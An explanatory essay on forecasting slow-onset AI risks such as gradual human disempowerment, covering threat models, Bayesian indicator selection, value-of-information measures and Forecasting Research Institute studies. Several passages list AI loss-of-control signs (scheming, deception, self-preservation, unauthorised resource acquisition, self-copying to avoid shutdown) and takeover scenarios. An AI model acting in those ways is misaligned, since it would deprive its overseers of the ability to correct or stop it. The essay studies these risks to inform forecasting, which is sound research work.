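# Early indicators for forecasting slow-onset AI risks before their outcomes can be observed

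## Slow-onset AI risks and why their outcomes arrive too late

A slow-onset AI risk is one whose harm builds up through many small changes, with no single event that marks its arrival. The example researchers discuss most is a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems take over work and decisions from people. Such a loss may be hard to reverse once it is obvious. Forecasters therefore have to rely on early signs and work out how well each one predicts the loss.

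The term "slow-onset" comes from disaster management. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's glossary, *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, lists drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease as slow-onset disasters, and earthquakes, flash floods and chemical explosions as sudden ones. Authorities often ignore slow-onset disasters until they face an emergency, while the damage accumulates, sometimes irreversibly, according to *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters* (Staupe-Delgado, 2019). This happens even though slow disasters leave more time to act and so should be easier to manage. One reason is that they often fall outside the mandate of disaster agencies. Another is that their effects are spread over a wide area, which makes them look milder than they are. Good early warning is not enough by itself, because political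 and practical obstacles to responding remain.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Research on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential, has mostly concerned sudden events. Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The usual example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent system that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips and removes the people who might switch it off. In this scenario, a single cause quickly affects every part of society and meets no resistance.

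Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that collapse has many causes. Different AI systems each do limited damage, which spreads through the connections between economic, political and military systems. The disruptions amplify one another, and society gradually loses its ability to recover. Then a further shock, which a healthier society would have survived, causes an unrecoverable collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, years of AI-made disinformation, mass surveillance, hackable household devices and job losses have already weakened most institutions when a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and existing distrust prevents a joint response.

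The collapse in that scenario happens on a particular date, so only the build-up is slow-onset under the definition above. A forecaster who watches only for the collapse will miss the build-up that made it possible. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but not in total. Gradual disempowerment is a clearer case of a slow-onset risk because it needs no triggering event.

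### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states today mostly produce outcomes that people want, however unevenly. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so a system that fails people badly enough eventually starts to fail too. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering, and they think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a large society without it.

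AI could remove the dependence. Earlier machines automated narrow tasks, and people moved on to other work. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know what to calculate. A system that can do almost any cognitive task more cheaply than a person would leave people no other work to move to. The argument depends mostly on this premise. Ordinary competition is enough to drive the change, even without AI systems that seek power or a sudden jump in what they can do, because a firm that has people check every decision loses ground to one that does not, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Expecting automation also speeds it up. If a skill looks likely to be automated in ten years, fewer people train in it, which increases the need to automate it.

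The pressures that now correct each system then weaken. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and payment for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Wages fund spending, which guides what firms produce. If AI does the work, wages shrink as a share of the economy, and so does household spending unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale. Strikes also lose their force once employers can replace workers with AI. Meanwhile, GDP could be growing fast, so the most familiar measure of economic health would not reveal the problem.

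Governments face a similar change. A state that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has reasons to educate them, give them some say, and avoid orders they would refuse to carry out. The best evidence that this need matters comes from rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources. They depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be more independent of them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits might also become more independent of its citizens, and automated policing would remove officers who can refuse orders. Elections could continue while less and less depended on their results. Rentier states still needed human soldiers and officials, so they suggest the direction of the effect but not how large it could become.

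Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Beliefs and practices have so far spread through people, so a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems come to write, select and pass on much of what circulates, this limit on harmful beliefs becomes weaker.

The paper argues that these three systems can't be relied on to keep each other in check, because fixing a problem in one often shifts it to another. If a government taxes AI companies to pay an income to people who can no longer earn one, the money supports those people, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. If the government regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens, it takes away some of their control over what they read and hear. Firms that profit from automation can also spend the proceeds on lobbying for more automation.

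In the milder outcome, people might remain rich in absolute terms but lose their share of the decisions. In the harsher one, land, energy and eventually necessities might be priced out of their reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts such outcomes as permanent only if humanity has lost both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it. Handing decisions to AI does not meet this test if people keep the right to overrule it, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Forecasters therefore need separate evidence that influence will be lost and that the loss will last.

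### Harms that interact

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a similar risk, but one that comes from several different harms making each other worse rather than from one mechanism at work across society. The model consists of three claims. HARMS is the claim that AI will do damage in several distinct ways, including cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. INTERACTION is the claim that the combined damage will be much greater than the sum of what each harm would do alone. CATASTROPHE is the claim that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

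The argument depends mainly on INTERACTION, which Bales supports by arguing that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with others. Rising inequality can produce unrest and weaken the state. Institutions that are busy with one crisis have few resources left for the next, as when covid used up the spare capacity of British hospitals. Wealthy people can buy protection from many harms, which leaves those with the most power to act the least aware that action is needed. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is. Bales then sketches several routes to catastrophe, including extreme concentration of power and a handover of decisions to AI systems that no one steers, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. A takeover by power-seeking AI also becomes easier in a society that has lost the capacity to respond.

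Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to deserve study, just as NASA studies how a mission might fail without predicting that it will. The analysis deliberately sets aside cases where AI helps more than it harms, for instance by strengthening cyber defence. It gives forecasters a list of things to watch and a reason to watch them together, but does not estimate probabilities.

### Would nobody correct it?

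The most direct challenge to these accounts comes from a sociological paper, *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), which objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues model the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People who lose their livelihoods tend to organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules to protect its members from AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also expects branching paths, rather than the "global and permanent" loss that Kulveit and colleagues foresee, because countries differ. The European Union has a tradition of strong labour protection, the Chinese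 Communist Party keeps a tight grip on the economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures.

The charge is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protest and revolution but expect each to lose its force. That expectation is itself a forecast, and nobody has shown that a state with good enough surveillance can head off unrest indefinitely. Still, history gives good grounds for expecting resistance but much weaker grounds for expecting it to succeed, because Jedlička's precedents come from times when employers and governments still needed workers, and that need is now in dispute. Jedlička also grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI.

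There is also a technical reason for doubt. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful in society, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. The two sides disagree about whether organised resistance will grow as AI spreads, and whether it will change what companies and governments do. Both should become visible within years, so the question, though still open, can be partly answered in advance.

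### Why waiting for the outcome fails

Waiting to see who is right about a slow-onset AI risk could take years or decades, and decisions about labour law, automated policing or the use of AI in ministries have to be made before then. The answer could also come too late to be of use, since permanent disempowerment by definition includes losing the means to undo it, which are votes, strikes, courts and public argument. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, these means weaken during the wait, so a response that would work early on might not work later.

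Forecasters of slow-onset risks also get no feedback while they wait. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and after a thousand forecasts knows how far to trust a falling barometer. No society has yet run without needing most of its people's labour, so there are no past cases that show how often a given sign came before that outcome, and no resolved forecasts to score. Rentier states and earlier waves of automation are partial substitutes, but each lacks the most important feature.

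People might not recognise the outcome even as it arrived. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) give three reasons such harms are hard to see: salience, attribution and measurement. Their main case is an individual who talks to a chatbot every day, but the same difficulties apply equally to institutions.

Salience is whether there is anything to notice. If a chatbot gives a dangerous instruction, someone can copy the answer and inspect it. A slow change in a user's confidence, or in their willingness to consider other views, may leave no such record, and each reply can look acceptable to a reviewer.

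The attribution problem is working out what caused an outcome. If a person becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. The same problem arises on a larger scale with institutions. If workers' share of national income falls, AI may be responsible, but so may trade or a change in labour law.

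Measuring a slow change is harder than testing a chatbot's answers, where the target behaviour is clear and anyone can repeat the test. Researchers have to decide what outcome counts, against what baseline, over what period, and how large a change is worth reporting. An average can hide a group that is doing badly, while a careless search through subgroups will turn up groups that only appear to be doing badly. Disaster agencies face the same problem. UNDRR's *Fast forwarding disaster tracking system to slow-onset events* notes that desertification has no clear start or end date, which makes its impact difficult to assess.

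Li and colleagues conclude from this that less visible harms may still be just as significant. But a harm that is hard to see and one that does not exist can look the same for a long time, so the absence of observed harm is weak evidence either way. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that tracking so many small effects may be impossible, and replies that this complexity is a reason to build monitoring that follows thresholds and compounding effects. She concedes that such monitoring needs a lot of development, and counts the choice of early warning signals among the open questions. Kulveit and colleagues propose some candidates, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation.

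### Indicators, and what one observation is worth

An *indicator* is anything observable now or soon that should change a forecast of the outcome. Indicators come in several kinds, and a hypothetical country helps to tell them apart. Its government gets most of its revenue from wage taxes, and the outcome to forecast is a lasting loss of citizens' influence over that government.

Suppose AI displaces many workers and the share of government revenue from wage taxes falls. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, this fall is a *precursor*, an indicator that is itself an earlier step on the causal pathway to the outcome, because a government that needs its taxpayers less has less reason to listen to them. No instrument measures citizens' influence on government, so a researcher might instead record how often the government adopts policies that most voters support in opinion polls. That record is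 a *proxy*, a measure used in place of something that cannot be measured directly or in time. A jump in the share prices of firms that sell automated administration would be neither a precursor nor a proxy, because it is not a step on the pathway and does not stand in for anyone's influence, but it would still be worth knowing about.

A forecaster might compare two rival hypotheses about this country. Under *drift*, citizens' influence declines and nothing restores it. Under *correction*, voters and unions organise and the government keeps answering to them. Both hypotheses start with AI displacing workers, so a fall in wage taxes is about equally probable under either and doesn't help the forecaster choose between them, even though it is part of the pathway. The government's later behaviour is more useful, because policy is much more likely to stop following voters' wishes for several years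 under drift. This kind of observation is a *discriminating indicator*, one whose expected result differs between rival hypotheses.

How far should it move the forecast? Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a forecaster gives drift a probability of 10% and correction 90%, so the odds on drift are 1 to 9. Policy then departs from voters' wishes, which the forecaster had judged 60% probable under drift and 20% probable under correction. The likelihood ratio is 3, and multiplying the odds by it gives 3 to 9, which is a 25% probability of drift.

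Counting countries gives the same answer. Out of 100 countries like this one, 10 are drifting and 90 are correcting themselves. Policy departs from what voters want in 6 of the drifting countries and 18 of the others, so 6 of the 24 countries with this sign, or 25%, are drifting. If policy had stayed close to what voters wanted, the ratio would have been 40% to 80%, or one half, and the probability of drift would have dropped to about 5%. The fall in wage taxes has a ratio near 1, so it leaves the probability at 10%.

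Even a fairly strong sign, then, leaves drift less likely than the alternative. The result is also only as reliable as the figure of 3 used to calculate it. A doctor can get such a figure by counting past patients, but a forecaster of slow-onset AI risk has no past cases to count and must argue for one from a view of how the process works. Jedlička would probably not agree with Kulveit and colleagues on the figure.

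Climate forecasters have a firmer basis for prediction than AI forecasters because physics connects current measurements, such as greenhouse gas levels, to later warming. A physical theory of capability growth would try to do something similar for AI by deriving what systems can do from measurable quantities such as computation, data and energy. It would cover the early part of the pathway, from resources to capabilities. Whether the indicators need such a theory is a separate question.

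## Choosing indicators that separate rival forecasts

The most useful indicators are those that would lead at least one of two rival forecasters to change their forecast. Most of the hundreds of things researchers could track about AI would not do this. A worried forecaster and a relaxed one can watch the same test scores rise, or read about the same accident, and each keep their original forecast. Forecasters have to choose indicators before the results come in, because afterwards each side can easily decide that it had predicted whatever happened.

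### From an outcome to a short list

The procedure has four steps: state the outcome, draw the pathway to it, list events along the pathway, and keep the events whose likelihood differs between rival hypotheses. For example, the rival hypotheses for the country in the previous section are drift, in which citizens lose their influence for good, and correction, in which the government keeps answering to them.

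The forecaster states the outcome precisely enough that a judge could rule on whether it happened. "Citizens lose their influence" is too vague, because two honest people could disagree about whether it had happened. A usable version might be that, for ten consecutive years before 2060, the government is as likely to adopt a policy that most voters oppose as one that most voters support, and no election, strike or court ruling reverses a major decision. People will disagree about the ten years and about what counts as major, but they can argue about this now, while nobody knows which answer would suit them.

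In this pathway, AI displaces workers, revenue from wage taxes falls, the government needs its taxpayers less, policy stops following voters' wishes, people push back, and the pushback fails. Jedlička could agree with Kulveit and colleagues on the early steps and still disagree about the last one, which is whether organised resistance works. This is a problem for early warning, because the steps that come soonest may be the least useful for separating the hypotheses.

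For each step, the forecaster lists events that someone could observe and date, then estimates each event's probability under each hypothesis. The figures below are invented.

| Event within ten years | Probability under drift | Probability under correction | Likelihood ratio if it happens | Likelihood ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system beats every human expert in a famous contest | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 |
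| Wage taxes fall by a third as a share of revenue | 80% | 75% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Policy departs from voters' wishes for several years | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Strikes by displaced workers win a lasting change in the law | 15% | 60% | 0.25 | 2.1 |

The AI victory would make headlines around the world, but it would not change the odds, because it was 95% likely under both hypotheses. The strikes are the best test of the four, though they might get only a few paragraphs in the business pages. If the strikers win, the odds on drift fall to a quarter of what they were, and if they don't, the odds roughly double.

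Other events are dramatic but would not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, gives the example of an imaginary forecaster called Eve. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, and the chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030 at 15%. Her 3% estimate would stay the same whether or not the attack happened, so the attack is useless as an indicator for this forecast.

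*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on getting experts to put numbers on their beliefs, adds the rule that an indicator must not be judged by the same test as the outcome. The row about policy departing from voters' wishes nearly breaks this rule, because several years of unresponsive policy are the beginning of the outcome as stated above. This overlap is partly why the row's ratio looks so good.

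### Possible signs and documented ones

Intelligence analysts keep lists of indicators to warn of threats. Their method, called indications and warning, distinguishes a potential indicator, which would signal the threat if it appeared, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the indicator is appearing. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, applies the method to the danger that operators can no longer stop an AI system or undo what it does.

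The institute lists seven potential indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of an unintended goal, and gradual drift in a system's behaviour after release. It finds documented cases of all seven across experiments, academic research and products in use, and grades the evidence on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 means the signs have appeared only in research settings, level 3 means several incidents in live products show a consistent pattern, and level 5 means controls have failed and harm is widespread.

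Separating potential signs from documented ones prevents a long list of things that could go wrong from being treated as evidence that they are going wrong, which is a common mistake. But a documented sign may still not help a forecaster choose between rival forecasts. Suppose an experimenter builds a test to provoke deception and succeeds. Deception moves from potential to documented, yet someone who thinks that AI will remain controllable may have expected the same result. The levels show how widely a behaviour has appeared, but a forecaster still needs to ask how much more probable that pattern is if people are losing control than if they are not.

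### What the answer to a question is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how much a forecaster should update if an event happens, but it doesn't account for how likely the event is. A forecaster who could study only one question would want to know its value of information, which is how much its answer should improve the forecast on average.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 10% to the lasting loss of influence and 20% to some earlier event. If the event happens, the forecast for the loss will rise to 30%. If it doesn't, the forecast will fall to 5%. These numbers are consistent because 20% of 30 plus 80% of 5 is 10.

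To put a value on the question, the forecaster needs a penalty for being wrong. A common one is squared error, the square of the gap between the probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 10% costs 0.81 if the outcome happens and 0.01 if it does not:

expected penalty now = 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09

Once the forecaster knows whether the event happened, the expected penalty is 0.21 at a forecast of 30% and 0.0475 at a forecast of 5%:

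expected penalty after the answer = 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.08

The answer saves 0.01, about 11% of the 0.09 that an oracle revealing the outcome would save.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different penalty. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Writing U for the outcome and c for the earlier event, they define the value of information as

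VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U if c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U if not c), P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no outcome, when a forecast moves from p to q,

KL(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the improvement in log score that the forecaster can expect from holding q instead of p, if q is right. McCaslin and colleagues then divide this improvement by the entropy, or uncertainty, of the original forecast, which is the most that any information could be worth to the forecaster. They call the result the percentage of maximum value of information. The question in the example scores 13.6% on this measure, compared with 11% under squared error.

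The two rules disagree far more about very small probabilities. The log rule counts a move from 0.1% to 10% as a huge change because the probability rises a hundredfold, while squared error counts it as a move of about ten percentage points. Forecast probabilities of extinction are often tiny, so the choice of rule can determine which question ranks first.

A question can inform two forecasters without reducing their disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the value of discrimination, as the forecasters' current disagreement minus the disagreement expected after the question is answered. They measure disagreement by what each forecaster would gain from adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. If the two differ on how likely each answer is, the calculation uses a compromise between their odds. The value is positive if the answer is expected to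 reduce their disagreement and negative if it is expected to increase it.

Suppose that a pessimist puts the chance of the loss of influence at 40% and a sceptic puts it at 5%, a gap of 35 points. The pessimist thinks some earlier event is 60% likely, and would revise the 40% forecast to 50% if it happened and to 25% if it did not. The sceptic thinks the event is 10% likely, and would revise the 5% forecast to 23% if it happened and to 3% if it did not. If the event happens, the gap shrinks to 27 points because the sceptic's forecast rises more than the pessimist's. If it does not, the gap shrinks to 22 points, mostly because the pessimist's forecast falls.

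Now suppose both forecasters think the event is 90% likely. Each will hold one new forecast if the event happens and another if it doesn't, and these two, weighted by their chances, must average out to the forecast that person holds today. Because both use the same weights, the average gap between them afterwards cannot be smaller than the gap now. This is a reason to ignore a dramatic event that both sides expect, even though it may teach each of them something.

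### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews could produce better questions than the ones people already forecast. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. Each interview lasted about an hour. The outcome to be forecast was human extinction by 2100, which they defined as AI causing the world's population to fall below 5,000.

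Each interviewee gave a probability for that outcome and then built a conditional tree, a diagram of events in which each link shows how much more or less probable one event makes the next. The interviewer asked for an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise the interviewee's estimate a lot, then repeated the exercise for two later dates. The links did not have to be causal, so the tree could include events that were not precursors. There was a $1,000 prize for the best questions.

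Interviewees mostly gave rough ideas, which a separate team turned into 75 resolvable forecasting questions. One interviewee imagined a warning in which AI denies many people control over their own lives in an important administrative domain, for example through a blacklist. The question writers gave this warning five tests, any one of which would count if met in a single country by 2030. One test was AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year, and another was AI systems keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The writers also adjusted thresholds when a question looked almost certain to resolve one way, because the answer would provide little information.

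Eight superforecasters then rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these ratings, together with rankings from five colleagues who stood in for the experts, to choose a short list. The same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and eleven experts each rated a few. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

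Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. If the two sets were equally informative, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in forty. For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the thirteen interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten popular ones.

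The table gives some of the scores that McCaslin and colleagues report, as percentages of the maximum value of information.

| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million unintended deaths and the world's response fails | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
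| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and, by the available tests, aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test (a popular question) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Charitable giving collapses, or corruption or autocracy rises sharply | 2050 | 0.26% | 0.25% |
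| AI systems buy over $1 million of goods or services a year on their own | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The ninefold figure should be read with caution. The popular questions were a weak baseline, since people forecast them out of interest and nobody chose them as signs of extinction. The interview questions had also been filtered, and the people who later gave the scores did much of the filtering.

A single answer also had a large effect. One superforecaster thought there was only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut many people out of services by 2030, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if this happened. That answer scored 25% of the maximum. The other seven superforecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%, and three of them would not have changed their forecast at all. Under squared error, the same answer would have scored about 5%. McCaslin and colleagues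 keep such answers in the average because an outlier in a tiny sample may represent a real faction. They also report no statistically significant differences between individual questions, so the order of the table is unreliable.

The experts, who were the people most worried about AI, thought the observations most able to change their minds would arrive decades from now, which is discouraging for anyone who needs early signs. Their questions for 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for their 2030 questions, one of the few statistically significant differences in the study. The superforecasters saw almost no difference between early and late questions, though they expected to learn little from either.

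The method is also slow and expensive, and experts who gladly gave interviews were much less keen to rate questions. Language models may help by writing questions. According to the essay on conditional forecasting, people at a small event in 2023 rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, as more informative on average than questions written by other participants. The raters did not know which questions came from the model.

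### Two camps and a gap that barely moved

The institute also brought the two sides together on video calls. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 22 participants were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI. They forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

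The median worried participant's forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not the reason for these small changes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, lack of effort does not seem to explain the result, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well.

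The participants' main task was to find questions resolving by 2030 that would shift their forecasts. One of the best questions would close, on average, about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The institute expects a small effect because if one question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

A strong indicator for both sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would worry somewhat less if years of progress passed without one. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak indicators. Both groups also found it highly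 informative whether their own peers would change their minds, but that is evidence about opinion and only indirectly about AI.

Most indicators that would change one group's forecasts would not have changed the other's. The worried participants focused on alignment research (how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), while the sceptics focused on lethal technologies and harmful behaviour. The essay on conditional forecasting suggests that people often divide up the world differently. For example, two crises may be a single question to someone who thinks in terms of how competent institutions are, but separate questions to someone else. The essay proposes that each person fill in the other's tree to find out whether they disagree about the events or about what the events would mean.

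A result like this is normal for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects, and the most common result was a better understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. The sample included only people who had finished a collaboration, so it may make the method look more successful than it is.

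The forecasting record so far also favours neither superforecasters nor subject experts. An earlier tournament brought together 169 people from the two groups, and 38 of its short-range questions could be checked by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the groups were about equally accurate overall. A forecaster choosing indicators should therefore collect ratings from both groups and keep them separate, because an average would hide that a question matters a great deal to one group and not at all to the other.

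### What forecasts of extinction say about slow harms

These studies show that forecasters can measure how informative a question is, and that they can find better questions through careful interviews than by choosing popular ones. Both lessons apply to slow-onset risks, but the scores do not carry over, because a question's value depends on the outcome being forecast.

The question about charitable giving, corruption and autocracy came last among the experts' later questions and scored only 0.26% with the superforecasters. Both groups apparently expected to learn almost nothing from a rise in autocracy about whether AI will kill everyone. They might learn a good deal from it about whether citizens will lose their influence over government, but nobody in the study had to forecast that. AI systems that buy things on their own, or do the jobs of chief executives, could likewise matter more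 for forecasting gradual disempowerment than extinction.

The same caution applies to economic effects. They were weak tests of whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. They are precursors of gradual disempowerment, but a precursor such as the fall in wage taxes can still be a poor test of it. To find out how informative economic effects are about slow harms, someone would have to ask people who disagree about those harms.

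The definition of catastrophe also leaves out much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. It doesn't cover a future in which people remain alive, numerous and comfortable but no longer decide anything important, because humanity would have neither died out nor collapsed. The collaboration did ask about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including very low well-being and large falls in population. The two sides almost agreed on the probability of such harms, with a median forecast of 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics.

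The institute came close to asking about gradual disempowerment when it asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. At the median, both groups expected this to happen eventually, but the worried group's answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. These answers are not forecasts of harm, because a world in which AI is the main force need not be a bad one.

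Both groups also expected powerful AI this century. For AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. The arrival of such AI would therefore do almost nothing to show which group was right. The sceptics expected a long interval between AI that can do most cognitive work and AI that is in charge. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The most useful indicators for slow-onset risk are probably those that can be observed during that interval. They would show whether people who work alongside very capable AI still make the decisions, and whether the remaining human tasks give people any bargaining power.

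Another limit is that the collaboration and the main ratings in the trees study date from 2023. When seven of the superforecasters returned in 2024 to judge combinations of events, two had raised their probability of extinction about fourfold, which lifted the group's average from about 0.25% to 0.94%. McCaslin and colleagues think that recent events or the exercise of working through scenarios may have caused this. Either way, indicators need fresh ratings from time to time.

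### When a warning might lower the risk

The experts in the trees study thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely as they had first estimated if AI systems shut many people out of services by 2030. Will Aldred questioned this in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Such an event would raise the estimated risk by suggesting that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, but it might also lower it by frightening governments and companies into acting. Aldred thought it far from obvious which effect was larger, and added that the most dangerous systems might be good at giving no warning.

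The institute replied that it had wondered the same thing. Part of the answer is that these were conditional forecasts. The experts gave their overall probability of extinction in a world where the event happens, and that world includes whatever people do in response, so in principle the 1.9 is already a net figure. But this does not show that the experts thought about the response, which is what Aldred doubted. At least one superforecaster would have lowered their estimate of the risk after the same event.

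It is better to include the world's response in the question. The superforecasters' top-rated question resolves yes only if AI causes more than a million deaths that nobody intended and a panel of experts then finds that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance, but on average a yes would have multiplied their probability of extinction by 23. The interviewee who proposed the question about people losing access to services had also specified an inadequate response, but none of the five tests in the final version mentions one.

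There is a little evidence on how strongly governments react. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has passed many thresholds, such as passing professional exams, that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and that none of them on its own changed policy dramatically. But those were displays of ability, and people may react more strongly to deaths or lost savings.

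Aldred's objection is strongest against indicators that record only a harm. A forecaster can address it by recording the harm and the response separately. Suppose an automated welfare system wrongly cuts off 100,000 people. This failure may be about equally likely under drift and correction, since governments hand work to AI in both. But the government is much more likely to restore the payments and let officials overrule the system under correction. Its response in the following months is therefore better evidence than the failure for deciding between the two forecasts.

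### Three disputes and what would settle them

Sarma and colleagues sort expert disagreement about AI into disputes over capability, diffusion and takeoff, and ask what evidence would resolve each one. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mainly mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Each dispute affects a different part of the pathway to a slow-onset harm.

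The capability dispute is about whether today's methods will lead to AGI if developers add more computing power and data, or whether AI needs fundamentally new ideas. Higher scores on familiar tests cannot settle this, because both sides expect them. Sarma and colleagues would instead examine whether systems from training runs costing $10 billion or more do well on problems unlike anything in their training, on questions of cause and effect, and on long, multi-step tasks. Broad success would favour the view that current methods are enough, while brittle performance would count against it. The test is limited because researchers still need better ways to tell real generalisation from skilful reuse of familiar patterns. Training cost may also be the wrong marker, since Sarma and colleagues note that gains from better algorithms could outweigh gains from more hardware.

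The diffusion dispute is about how fast AGI would change the economy and society once it existed. It matters most for slow-onset risk, because the two camps in the collaboration were divided over the same interval between capability and influence. One side points out that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and expects very capable systems to help with their own adoption. The other side points to regulation, liability, public resistance and the decades electricity took to raise productivity.

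Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle this dispute gradually. A small visible effect on national productivity could mean that AI is diffusing slowly, or that firms are still making the investments that come before a large gain. Reports from users are a poor substitute for measurement. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Settling the question may require watching how systems far more capable than those of early 2026 handle real obstacles to adoption, or a theory of how capable a system must be to overcome them. A forecaster could still make progress by following one kind of organisation, such as tax offices, and recording how long each takes to go from trying an AI system to letting it decide cases.

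The takeoff dispute is about how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level on key tasks, and whether outsiders would notice in time to respond. Some experts expect a gradual rise with visible effects at each stage. Others expect AI that does AI research to compress years of progress into months, possibly inside a laboratory before the public sees it. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more. If the second group is right, a society that relies on economic indicators could have much less time to respond than it expects.

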